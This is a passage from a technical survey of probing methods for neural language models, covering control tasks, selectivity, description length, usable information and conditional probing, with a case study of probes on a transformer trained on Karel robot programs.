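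Hewitt and Liang also compared the mistakes of the linear and MLP probes. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the MLP often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun, although its Treebank tag is singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. They suspect that the MLP found one cue for "plural" and another for "proper noun" and combined them itself. If so, the MLP made the error by computing a category that ELMo had not, without memorizing anything.

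### Comparing layers

Earlier studies found that ELMo's first layer was better than its second for part-of-speech tagging, but the second layer has higher selectivity. The table gives the linear probe's results, including those for an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's trained word vectors. The random-tag column is calculated from the other two.

| Hidden states | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
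|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained layer | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes use word identity as a clue to the tag, and that this clue is easier to find in layer 1 than in layer 2. They argue that a probe that still reaches 96.6% on layer 2 must therefore rely on something ELMo learned from context. Judged by accuracy alone, layer 2 might seem to hold nothing about parts of speech beyond what the word vectors supply, because it is barely better than the untrained layer.

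That is a reasonable argument for preferring layer 2 to the untrained layer, because layer 2 has slightly higher accuracy on real tags and makes memorizing much harder. It is a weaker argument for preferring layer 2 to layer 1. From layer 1 to layer 2, accuracy falls by 0.6 points on real tags and 6.0 on random tags, so layer 2 is more selective only because words are harder to recognize from it. That can happen without the layer representing parts of speech any better, and Hewitt and Liang don't settle which layer represents them better. For dependency edges, the bilinear probe is actually less selective on layer 2 (6.2) than on layer 1 (6.7), although their text describes layer 2 as more selective for every probe.

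### The case for the most accurate probe

Pimentel and colleagues rejected the idea of choosing probes by selectivity. Their argument starts from the loss that a probe minimizes in training, the cross-entropy. For a label T and a hidden state h, the average loss in bits is

loss = H(T | h) + KL

H(T | h) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the hidden state is known. KL measures how far the probe's predicted probabilities are from the true ones, and it is never negative. Every probe therefore overstates the remaining uncertainty, and the best probe overstates it least. This is why they advise using the strongest probe available and see no difference between a network that encodes the tags and a probe that has learned them.

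They also objected to the control task itself. Its ideal solution is a lookup table with no trained weights, which returns the tag a word had in training, or the most common tag if the word is new. Maximizing selectivity therefore means picking a probe that is bad at memorizing. But memorizing is part of knowing a language, since speakers have to learn words one by one. As for "Systems", they replied that the more accurate probe makes fewer mistakes overall, so the selective probe is more likely to mislead.

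Their alternative, the control function, keeps the real labels and replaces the hidden state with something poorer. They used a vector that depends only on the word and not on its context, and defined the gain as

gain = I(T; h) − I(T; c(h))

where c(h) is the poorer version. In practice they trained one probe on each version and compared the losses. This is an input-only baseline restricted to a single word, and it supplies something that random tags cannot, namely how much the word alone reveals about its real tag.

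The word alone revealed most of the information about its part-of-speech tag in a comparison of multilingual BERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, with fastText, a set of word vectors that ignore context. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits initially, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given BERT's hidden state. The estimated gain from using BERT instead of fastText was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in the other six. The true gain cannot be negative, so these estimates show how far even well-tuned probes trained on limited data fall short of the ideal.

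*A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) argues that information-theoretic results about ideal probes are of limited use for real ones, because the 2020 argument needs a probe that matches the true distribution. The paper instead measures what a learner can extract from a given amount of data. When data are very scarce, a learner that uses BERT's hidden states can make worse predictions than one that uses only the labels' overall frequencies.

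Others defended the distinction that Pimentel and colleagues had dismissed. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rewrote the loss as

loss = H(T) − I(T; h) + KL

A loss can be low because the hidden state is informative or because the probe has come close to the ideal prediction. Zhu and Rudzicz match these two reasons to Hewitt and Liang's two explanations, but the match fails for the layer that only copies two bits, because neither I(T; h) nor KL shows whether the network or the probe computed the exclusive-or. In that layer, H(T) and I(T; h) are both one bit, so the loss equals KL. A trained MLP probe reduces it to zero, while a linear probe leaves it at one bit.

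Zhu and Rudzicz also compared how selectivity and gain rank probes. They trained more than 10,000 configurations on multilingual BERT and ranked them by each criterion. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. With correlations this weak, a researcher who picked the top probe by one criterion would often pick a different one by the other. Zhu and Rudzicz nevertheless describe the criteria in their abstract as in high agreement, because switching between accuracy and cross-entropy within one criterion gives correlations just as low (0.06 to 0.18), but two weak correlations of similar size don't show that the criteria agree.

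### Counting the effort

A further response was to measure how much work the probe has to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagined a sender who knows every word's tag and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the tags without any help, at log₂ 45, or about 5.5 bits, each. Both sides then train identical probes on those tags. The sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block, both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until no tags remain. The total length is

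t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(correct tag)

where t₁ is the number of tags in the first block, K the number of possible tags, and p the probability that the latest probe gave to the correct one. The sum runs over all later tags. If a simple pattern links hidden states to tags, the probe finds it early and the remaining tags cost little. A long list of exceptions keeps costing bits to the end.

Voita and Titov used the same ELMo model and text, and their probe had two hidden layers. Layer 0 holds ELMo's context-independent word vectors.

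| Layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousand bits, real tags | Thousand bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags take nearly twice as many bits to encode. A second way of computing description length, which removes unneeded units from the probe, gives similar results. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random ones. Description length was also more stable than accuracy, since changing the random seed reversed the order of layers 1 and 2 by accuracy but not by length.

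Description length ranks layer 1 above layer 2 for parts of speech, the reverse of the ranking by selectivity. The two methods disagree because selectivity subtracts the random-tag result, and Voita and Titov rank the layers without it. Subtracting the bits for real tags from the bits for random tags gives 419 thousand at layer 1 and 602 thousand at layer 2, which would favour layer 2 again, so the change of unit does not explain the disagreement.

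Description length partly provides the measure of "ease of extraction" that Pimentel and colleagues had asked for, and it removes the need to tune the probe's size by hand. But it measures how easily a probe can obtain the tags, so it is also short when the probe can easily compute them from input retained in the representation.

### Random labels also test the hidden state

A control task is supposed to isolate the probe. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that it does not. Instead of attaching a classifier to GPT-2, they trained a short series of vectors to place in front of the text, left the network fixed, and read the tag from its next-token prediction. They compared this prompting probe with an MLP and a linear probe, on the trained network and on one with random weights:

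| Probe | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Real tags, untrained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 13.1% | 7.7% |
| MLP | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 47.9% | 45.7% |
| Linear | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 38.8% | 35.8% |

The prompting probe is the least trustworthy of the three by selectivity but the most trustworthy by the untrained-network baseline, because on an untrained network it scores barely above the 12.6% that comes from always guessing the most common tag. Li and colleagues attribute this contradiction to the assumption that only the probe can account for a score on random labels. The score also depends on the network, since all three probes did worse on random tags when the network was untrained. The prompting probe's score fell from 74.5% to 7.7%.

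The reason is that a random tag is still a function of the word. The easier a word is to recognize from the hidden state, the easier its random tag is to learn, and trained and untrained networks differ in how recognizable they make words. The prompting probe also works through the network's own layers, which can do much of the recognizing for it, so its collapse on the untrained network is ambiguous too. It may show that the probe learns little by itself, or only that it needs a working network to learn anything.

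The same dependence can make selectivity negative for variables that a network does represent. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 variables through the training of two Pythia language models, with 410 million and one billion parameters. Selectivity was negative at every stage of training for two of the variables, a word's distance from the word it depends on and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, even though accuracy on the real labels rose steadily. Wang and colleagues explain that these two variables depend mostly on context, while the control labels depend on word identity, which a linear probe can read easily.

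For many of the other variables, the control score hardly changed during training, so selectivity was little more than the real score shifted down. For word-sequence statistics, it was shifted up, because the control score was negative. Wang and colleagues had put different word sequences in the training and test sets, so the control probe couldn't use memorized labels on the test set and did worse than a constant guess. The size of a selectivity figure can therefore depend as much on how researchers split their data as on the network.

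### A random bit for every pair of digits

The units column of an addition problem shows what a control task misses when the variable is algorithmic. Each of the 100 possible digit pairs serves as a word type and gets a random bit that stays the same in every problem. If 3 + 4 gets a 1, every problem with 3 + 4 in the units column has the label 1. As with words, every pair appears in both the training and test sets.

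Suppose the hidden state holds only the two digits. A linear probe gets every units carry right, because the carry is a threshold on the digits' sum. On the random bits, the probe can give each value of each digit its own weight, 20 in all, then add the weights for the two digits and compare the total with zero. Raising all ten weights for one digit and lowering all ten for the other by the same amount leaves every total unchanged, so 19 free parameters remain to fit 100 random bits.

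They are far too few to fit most sets of random bits. The probe can fit a set perfectly only if no four pairs form an exclusive-or pattern like the one that limits linear probes on the units digit of the sum. Of the 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label the pairs, about 8.8 × 10¹⁵ meet this condition, or fewer than one in 100 trillion. A probe fitted by least squares gets about 68% of the random bits right on average, and the best possible weights would do somewhat better.

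Based on the least-squares figure, the carry probe has a selectivity of about 32 points, close to the 33.0 of Hewitt and Liang's most selective tagging probe. This would usually count as an excellent result, even though the probe does all the addition and the layer computes nothing.

Now suppose the network does compute the carry and stores it as an extra entry. The linear probe still scores 100% on the real task. Its one extra free parameter lets it do very slightly better on the random bits, so its selectivity goes down. The two layers therefore have almost the same selectivity, and the small difference wrongly favors the layer that doesn't store the carry.

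Choosing an MLP probe by selectivity can remove a protection that a linear probe offers. A linear probe can't exceed 75% accuracy on the units digit of the sum. An MLP with three hidden units can, but it is too small to memorize 100 random digits. A researcher who shrinks an MLP until it becomes selective may therefore end up with one just large enough to do the addition. Description length has the same weakness, because a probe can learn the carry rule from a few examples, whereas 100 random bits take about 100 bits to send with any probe.

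Control tasks therefore detect a probe that memorizes, but not one that easily computes the variable. This limitation matters more for algorithmic variables, which by definition follow from short rules, than for parts of speech, where no short rule links a word's spelling to its tag and memorizing is the main danger.

Descriptions of the method often claim more than it can show. Barez and colleagues write in their 2026 survey that high selectivity shows that a hidden state "genuinely encodes the target property", but the carry probe is a counterexample. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), which probes modern language models for word forms, takes higher selectivity to mean that a probe extracts real linguistic information instead of memorizing, but a probe might do neither.

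A similar gap appears when researchers apply controls to algorithmic variables. *Refit the Probe* (2026) tests probes for parity (whether a count is odd or even), bracket depth and the running product of a series of permutations. For the control, it shuffles whole sequences of labels among the inputs. Control probes stay within a fraction of a point of the baseline, while real probes reach or nearly reach 100% on parity and bracket depth, and at least 93.8% on permutations. But shuffled labels bear no relation to the input, so a probe that computed the variable itself would produce the same contrast. Bracket depth is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, which a linear probe can compute if the hidden state still holds the brackets. Parity is safer because a linear probe cannot compute it from separate bits, but that protection comes from the choice of probe and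 would exist without the control.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count the letters in words, argues that control tasks do not apply to it because it tests its probes on words absent from training, where a memorized list would not help. This rules out memorization, but a probe could still compute the count itself. The number of times a letter occurs is a sum over the positions in the word, and a linear probe can add it up if those positions are readable.

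An ordinary test set can sometimes detect memorization without a control task. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), 591 MLP probes fitted their training data almost perfectly, but 426 of them failed on test data. The ordinary test set was enough to reveal this problem, though the paper presents it as the kind that control tasks exist to detect. Control tasks are needed when the same words, or the same pairs of digits, appear in both the training and test sets.

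One remedy is to add a control for whatever simple route to the answer seems most likely. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to test whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, requires both a random-label control and the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of questions. For carries, the equivalent of that classifier is a probe trained on the digits, which would score 100%. Researchers can also design controls that keep the structure of the real task, so that a probe able to compute the real variable could also compute the control variable.

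### Labels fitted to a position in the reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* shows how a control can target one suspected shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will correct a direct answer, and early states correct the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well by estimating a state's position in the reasoning and predicting the usual success rate at that position.

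Two controls test for this. The first gives all states at the same position a single random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by recognizing positions. The second shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which keeps each position's true success rate but randomizes which questions succeed there. The scores below are averages over 25 tasks. They give the probability that a probe ranks a successful state above an unsuccessful one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

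| Model | Real labels | One random label per position | Labels shuffled within each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

The last column is the more useful control because it measures how much the suspected shortcut helps on the real task, which is very little. A probe that recognized every position perfectly would score 1.0 in the middle column, but its score in the last column would still be limited by how much success rates differ between positions. Probes scored higher with real labels than with shuffled ones for all 50 combinations of model and task, though only by 0.042 for Qwen on causal judgement questions, where the probe was close to guessing anyway.

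These results make position an unlikely explanation for the high scores, but shuffling labels between questions also removes every other cue that varies by question. Some questions may be easier and have more states that succeed, and a probe could learn to recognize those questions. A probe could also detect whether the written reasoning has already reached the answer. Either kind of probe would pass both controls. Shuffling labels among the states of each question would test the first possibility, because each question would keep its success rate. To test the second, researchers could train a classifier on the text written up to that point and compare its score with the probe's.

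## Robot programs given new meanings

A good control for an algorithmic variable should be as easy for the probe to compute as the variable itself. In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2024; first posted in 2023) built such a control by changing what the commands in a small programming language mean. They trained a transformer with 350 million parameters, very small by current standards, to write programs that steer a robot, and probed its hidden states for the robot's movements. They then tested whether a new probe could use the same hidden states to predict how the robot would have moved under the new meanings. The control is still of interest because it is meant to detect probes that compute the variable, which random labels cannot do.

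### The robot and the probes

The programs were written in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid containing obstacles and markers. Jin and Rinard used 8×8 grids and five commands. The move command takes the robot one space forward unless an obstacle is in the way. The turnRight and turnLeft commands turn it 90 degrees, and putMarker and pickMarker add or remove a marker where it stands. The programs had no loops or conditions, so each command produced exactly one new state.

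The training text contained 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 commands. Each program followed five pairs of grids that showed the world before and after the program ran, but never in between. The model learned only to predict the next token. By the end of training, it wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

Jin and Rinard recorded the hidden state just before the model wrote each command, and averaged it over all layers to get one list of 1,024 numbers. They then ran the program, including the new command, to find the robot's true state. Their probes predicted the robot's direction, its position relative to its starting point, and whether it faced an obstacle. The score is the geometric mean of the three accuracies (the cube root of their product). A linear probe scored 63.2%, and MLP probes with one and two hidden layers scored 79.1% and 82.3%, respectively.

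Jin and Rinard used short programs to test whether the model had recalled these states from its training text. Every training program had at least six commands, so the training text never included the result of a shorter one. Yet after a single command, the larger MLP probe got the robot's direction right 89.1% of the time and its position 93.3% of the time.

This is good evidence against recall, but short programs are also the easiest for a probe to execute. After eight commands, accuracy on position was only 62.9%. Jin and Rinard consider this decline consistent with execution, because errors build up over a long program, but errors would build up whether the model or the probe executed it.

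### A list that the probe could execute

The rival explanation, which Jin and Rinard call the "syntactic record" hypothesis, is that the hidden states contain only the inputs and a list of the commands so far, and that the probe learns to execute the list. In MIT News' *LLMs develop their own understanding of reality as their language abilities improve* (2024), Jin compared such a probe to a forensic analyst who receives a pile of data containing only raw instructions and finds a clever way to extract and follow them.

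Executing the list takes little work. Number the directions clockwise, with north as 0, east as 1, south as 2 and west as 3. The robot's direction is then

d = d₀ + R − L (mod 4)

where d₀ is its starting direction, R the number of right turns and L the number of left turns. Like the last digit of a sum, this value wraps around, which makes it hard for a linear probe but not for an MLP. The measured accuracies fit this pattern. Depending on the number of commands, the linear probe got the direction right between 46.7% and 59.9% of the time, and the larger MLP between 75.0% and 89.1%. The model may store the direction in a nonlinear form, or the MLP may be calculating it.

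As with carries, a control task with random labels could not distinguish these explanations, because a probe would have high selectivity whether it executed the list or read the robot's state directly. Jin and Rinard point out that assigning random features to each program state destroys the structure that the rival hypothesis depends on, which is how commands combine into a program.

### The same programs under new rules

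Their test keeps that structure and changes only what the individual commands do:

1. Keep the programs and the hidden states already recorded.
2. Reassign the meanings of the commands.
3. Run the same programs again from the same starting grids, and record the robot's new states.
4. Train a new probe to predict these new states from the old hidden states.
5. Compare its score with that of the original probe.

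Jin and Rinard tried two sets of new meanings. "Flip" swaps left and right turns, while "adversarial" changes every command:

| Command | Original meaning | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| pickMarker | Remove a marker | Remove a marker | Turn right |
| putMarker | Add a marker | Add a marker | Turn left |
| turnRight | Turn right | Turn left | Move forward |
| turnLeft | Turn left | Turn right | Turn right |
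| move | Move forward | Move forward | Turn left |

Suppose the robot starts out facing north with no obstacles nearby, and the program is turnRight, move, turnLeft, move. The table shows where it is after each command:

| Command | Original | Flip |
|---|---|---|
| turnRight | At the start, facing east | At the start, facing west |
| move | 1 space east, facing east | 1 space west, facing west |
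| turnLeft | 1 space east, facing north | 1 space west, facing north |
| move | 1 east and 1 north, facing north | 1 west and 1 north, facing north |

If the hidden state contains only the starting grid and the four commands, the right-hand column should be no harder for a probe to learn than the middle one. If it contains the robot's original position instead, the new probe has to compute more, and its score should fall.

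### Accuracy under the new meanings

The scores did fall, for every probe and both sets of meanings:

| Probe | Original | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Jin and Rinard conclude that the hidden states contain more than a list of commands. They also found that the gap between original and flip scores widened over the second half of training, as the model got better at writing correct programs. MIT News overstated the result when it described the new probe as unable to interpret the model, because the larger MLP lost only 1.7 points under flip.

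When Jin and Rinard subtracted the flip score, some misleadingly high scores from early in training also disappeared. About 20% of the way through training, the model wrote the same program for every set of grids, repeating pickMarker nine times. The robot never moved or turned, so a probe could score well just by identifying the robot's starting state.

They think this shows that the control works. But flip does not change what the pickMarker program does, so both probes train on identical labels and the difference for that program must be zero whatever the hidden states contain. Adversarial meanings do change what pickMarker does, and the difference between original and adversarial scores was noisy and often negative in this phase.

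### Translating the state or executing the list

The larger MLP kept most of its accuracy under new meanings. Training gave the model no reason to represent where the robot would have gone under different rules, so the new probe must have computed this from something else. It could have executed a list of commands or translated the original state into the new one.

Translation is simple under flip. Without obstacles, the new path is a mirror image of the original. The robot faces the same way as in the original after an even number of turns, and the opposite way after an odd number. An MLP can therefore compute the flip state from the original state and the starting direction, so its 80.6% could come from either computing the flip state or reading it.

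A linear probe would struggle to translate the original directions into the flip ones. Suppose the hidden state stores the starting direction and the original current direction as separate entries, with all combinations equally common. Flip swaps east and west if the robot started out facing north or south, and swaps north and south if it started out facing east or west. This is an exclusive-or pattern, so a linear probe can get at most 75% of the flip directions right, compared with 100% of the original ones. If the model tracks the robot, this helps explain why the linear probe lost more under flip than the MLPs did.

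Translating the original state into the new one cannot explain the adversarial scores. Four turnRight commands return the original robot to its starting position and direction, but under the adversarial meanings they move it four spaces forward. The new state therefore depends on which commands the program contained, not just on the original robot's starting and final states.

Jin and Rinard also probed for the robot's state one command earlier, which depends only on commands the model has already written. Under adversarial meanings, the larger MLP scored 82.5% on this earlier state and the linear probe scored 54.8%. The hidden states must therefore contain a fairly good record of the commands, or of earlier states that reveal them, and the larger MLP can use that record to compute the robot's state under rules the model never encountered.

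The original probe may not have worked this way, because a hidden state can hold both the commands and the robot's state. But the result shows that the hidden states contain everything the rival hypothesis needs. It also means that a drop of zero would not have refuted Jin and Rinard, because a probe that could execute any list of commands would do equally well under all meanings, even if the model tracked the robot perfectly. They argue that their control justifies using nonlinear probes, but the control becomes less informative as the probe gets better at executing programs.

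### Whether the new meanings are equally hard

The drop is evidence against the rival hypothesis only if the new states are as easy to compute from a list as the original ones. For flip, there is a good argument that they are. If a probe executes the list under the original meanings, exchanging its turnRight weights with its turnLeft weights produces a probe of the same size that executes the list under flip. The two probes are equally accurate if every program is as common as its mirror image and obstacles affect both paths equally.

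Adversarial meanings are harder. Four of the five commands turn the robot under these meanings, compared with two under the original meanings, where two others affect only markers. If all commands are equally common, the chance that the robot still faces its starting direction after one command drops from 60% with the original meanings to 20% with the adversarial ones.

*Latent Causal Probing* (2024) makes the same criticism, noting that the new rules replace commands that don't affect position or direction with commands that do. Accuracy could therefore have dropped because the task was harder, not because of anything the model had learned. The paper adds that Jin and Rinard never checked whether their new meanings met the conditions for a fair baseline. This is partly self-criticism, since Jin's doctoral thesis, *On the Acquisition of Formal Semantics in Statistical Models of Language*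 (2024), presents both methods as its own contributions. The thesis still concludes that language models can learn the hidden variables behind their training text.

Even flip may differ in difficulty from the original meanings for the programs the model writes, because they are written to solve a particular puzzle. Under the original meanings, these programs move the robot along a path to a known goal, while under flip they move it into a part of the grid unrelated to the task, where obstacles may block it more often. As training went on, the model's programs became shorter than the random ones it had learned from, as one would expect if it were leaving out useless commands such as moves into obstacles. If so, flip would become harder relative to the original meanings as the model improved. That alone could explain why Jin and Rinard found that the gap widened with the model's accuracy.

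### Hiding the output grids

The prompt also creates a problem because it includes the output grids. If the model's program is correct, these grids show where the robot ends up under the original meanings. A probe could use them to estimate the robot's state near the end of a program without executing anything. The prompt contains no such clue for flip or adversarial meanings, so the original probe has an advantage even if the hidden state holds only a copy of the prompt and a list of commands.

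The same clue may help predict future states. The larger MLP predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, while assuming that the robot's true current state would not change gives 75.6%. Jin and Rinard infer that the model encodes what it is going to write, but a probe with access to the output grid could also partly predict where the robot was going.

In an appendix, Jin and Rinard replaced the output grids with empty ones and fed the model the original random programs instead of letting it write its own. This removes the clue, and it also removes any bias in the model's choice of programs. The table compares the scores for the robot's state after the commands already in the text:

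| Probe | Original, outputs shown | Flip, outputs shown | Original, outputs hidden | Flip, outputs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.5% | 59.8% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 83.6% | 81.6% | 79.8% | 79.5% |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 85.6% | 83.9% | 82.5% | 82.4% |

With the outputs hidden, the MLP probes still predicted the robot's original state nearly as well as before, but they did just as well under flip, as the rival hypothesis predicts. This suggests that much of the flip gap in the main experiment came from the output grids or from the model's choice of programs. The empty grids may instead have disrupted the model's tracking of the robot, since it had never seen such prompts in training, and the MLPs may have made up for this by executing the commands themselves.

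Jin and Rinard nevertheless consider the appendix strong support for their view, because the adversarial scores for this state remained about 5 to 15 points below the original ones. But the adversarial task is harder in any case, so these gaps are weak evidence.

The linear probe's results for direction alone are better evidence that the model does some tracking. With the outputs hidden, the probe's accuracy was 3.1 points higher under the original meanings than under flip after five commands, and 1 to 2.3 points higher after six to nine. Obstacles do not affect the robot's direction, and random programs should contain left and right turns equally often. If the model stored only a list of the commands, the probe would therefore do no better under the original meanings. The gap is small, but it is the hardest result in the paper to explain without tracking.

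Averaging the hidden states over layers removed information about where in the network the commands and the robot's state were located. If the commands were readable in early layers and the robot's state only in later ones, comparing layers might have shown this, although attention copying information between tokens could also have made the state more readable in later layers. The experiments also did not intervene on the robot's state. Rinard told MIT News that they were not designed to show whether the model uses its internal model of the robot to solve the puzzles.

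### Later work on changed rules

To control for unequal difficulty, researchers could train a second model on the same kinds of programs, with output grids produced under the new meanings, and then probe both models for both sets of states. If the new meanings were simply harder, probes on both models would score lower for them. If each model tracked the robot under the rules it had learned, its probes would score best for those rules. The output grids would still have to be hidden at test time. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on board games with the same notation but different rules, which shows that such matched training sets can be built.

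*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) also changes the rules, but without using probes. It gives language models altered formal rules for unchanged programs and measures whether their reasoning follows those rules. This tests whether a model can set aside the usual meaning of a command, but not what its hidden states contain.

Recent results on larger models show that probes can recover a state written in the text much more accurately than one that must be computed from it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, probed models on Boxes, a task in which the contents of boxes change over the course of a text. Their probes identified the initially stated contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but the contents after the changes with at most 29%. On real Python code, probes for a variable's final value did about as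 well as picking at random among the candidate values in the prompt.

Ravulapalli and Chadha found a clearer signal in programs written so that the final value did not appear in the prompt. When the six models they tested gave wrong answers, probes recovered the correct value 5.8 to 9.3 times as often as random choice would. However, the models' own output scores were at least as informative as the probes. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude that a decisive test needs target values that are absent from the prompt, a condition that Jin and Rinard's output grids often did not meet.

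Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a more general standard, under which a representation counts as learned only if no function of the same simple kind as the probe could produce it directly from the input. For the robot, this would mean training the same three probes directly on the commands and starting grids. The larger MLP would probably do well on these, since it handled the adversarial meanings well. Its 82.3% on the hidden states would then fail the standard, while the linear probe's lower score might still pass.

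## A transformer that pools studies: baselines trained on the input alone

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard compares a probe on hidden states with the same kind of probe on the input. But any algorithmic variable can be computed from the input, so a strong enough probe trained on all of the input will score 100%, and no probe on hidden states can score higher. An input-only baseline is informative only once researchers have fixed which probes they allow and which part of the input the baseline may use.

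Pimentel and colleagues show that if researchers allow every possible probe, a perfect probe's gain from using BERT instead of the word alone equals the information that the rest of the sentence adds about the tag. This amount depends on the language, such as English or Basque, and would be the same for every network that preserves the information in its input. They therefore conclude that perfect probes provide insights about language but none about the network.

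It also matters which part of the input the baseline can use. For example, a linear probe on all the digits gets the tens carry right every time, so a probe on a hidden state cannot do better. A probe on the tens digits alone gets 95.5%, and a hidden state can supply the other 4.5 points only if it reflects the units column. The second baseline therefore tests whether the hidden state reflects the units column, but it cannot show whether the state holds the units carry or just the units digits.

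### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, gave the choice of probes a mathematical form. Let F be the set of allowed probes, X what the probe receives and Y the variable. The remaining uncertainty is the average loss of the best allowed probe:

H_F(Y | X) = the lowest average of −log₂ p(correct value of Y) that any probe in F achieves

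The usable information is the amount by which X reduces this uncertainty:

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y | nothing) − H_F(Y | X)

If F contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller F it is usually less, but it never drops below zero, because the definition requires F to include probes that ignore their input.

Processing can increase usable information but never mutual information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. In principle it holds as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does, but a reader with limited computing power can use only the plain text, so decryption creates usable information. Similarly, a linear probe gets no usable information about the exclusive-or of two bits from a layer that only copies them, but it gets one bit of usable information from a layer that computes and stores the exclusive-or.

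In a footnote, Pimentel and colleagues name this theory as a possible measure of "ease of extraction". Unlike description length, it depends only on how well the best allowed probe does, not on how many examples a probe needs. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses it to compare networks' representations.

Measuring usable information can detect a network's computation only if the allowed probes could not have computed the same result from the input themselves. The carry from the units digits has 0.99 bits of entropy, and a linear probe can recover all of it from the raw digits. A network that computes this carry therefore adds no usable information about it for linear probes.

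### When subtraction misleads

The obvious way to use a baseline is to subtract its score from the score on the hidden state. This goes wrong when the two contain different things. Suppose the variable is a whole number from 0 to 7, with all eight equally common, written as three binary digits. The baseline contains the first two digits and the hidden state only the last. For a linear probe:

| What the probe receives | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
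|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Baseline | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Hidden state | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Baseline and hidden state | 0 bits | 3 bits |

The hidden state contains exactly the information the baseline lacks, yet subtraction gives 1 − 2 = −1 bit, as if the state were worse than useless.

As a remedy, *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) proposes training one probe on the baseline and the hidden state together, training another on the baseline with zeros in place of the hidden state, and subtracting the second score from the first. In the example this gives 3 − 2 = 1 bit. The score no longer penalizes the hidden state for lacking information that the baseline already supplies.

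They used the method to revisit whether ELMo's first layer beats its second on parts of speech only because words are easier to recognize from it, a question Hewitt and Liang had left open. All the probes were linear, and the baseline was ELMo's context-independent word vectors. Subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gives 0.22 and 0.20. The first layer's lead halves but doesn't disappear, so part of it came from information already in the word vectors. For the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, the lead shrinks from 0.18 bits to 0.13.

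The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 12-layer transformer from 2019. Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's suggests that information about parts of speech decays in the later layers. Conditional probing shows that only the information already available in the word vectors decays there, while the information the network added from context persists much deeper. The fall in Llama-3's hundreds-carry curve may have a similar cause.

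Conditional probing does not distinguish a probe that reads a variable from one that computes it, though. Suppose the baseline is given one units digit and the hidden state contains a copy of the other. The baseline alone predicts the carry correctly 75% of the time, and a linear probe on both is always correct. The hidden state therefore scores 25 percentage points, even though the network has only copied a digit and the probe has done the addition. Adding the second digit to the baseline removes this false gain, but it also raises the baseline to 100%, so a network that did compute the carry would score zero too.

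### Weighting studies that disagree

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, chose a task simple enough to calculate how well any probe could do. The task is meta-analysis, a statistical method for combining several studies of the same question. Each simulated example contains 32 studies of one underlying effect, μ. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and a sampling variance σᵢ², which is small for large studies. The studies also differ for reasons other than chance, as if they had recruited different kinds of patients. The variance of these differences is τ², which no study reports.

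The right weight for each study depends on both kinds of variance:

wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

If two studies have sampling variances of 0.1 and 1 and τ² is 0, the first should get ten times the weight of the second. If τ² is 0.5, it should get only 2.5 times the weight, because even a very precise study may have measured an unusual group. Given τ², the best estimate of μ is S₂ / (S₁ + 1), where S₁ is the sum of the weights and S₂ is the sum of the weighted estimates.

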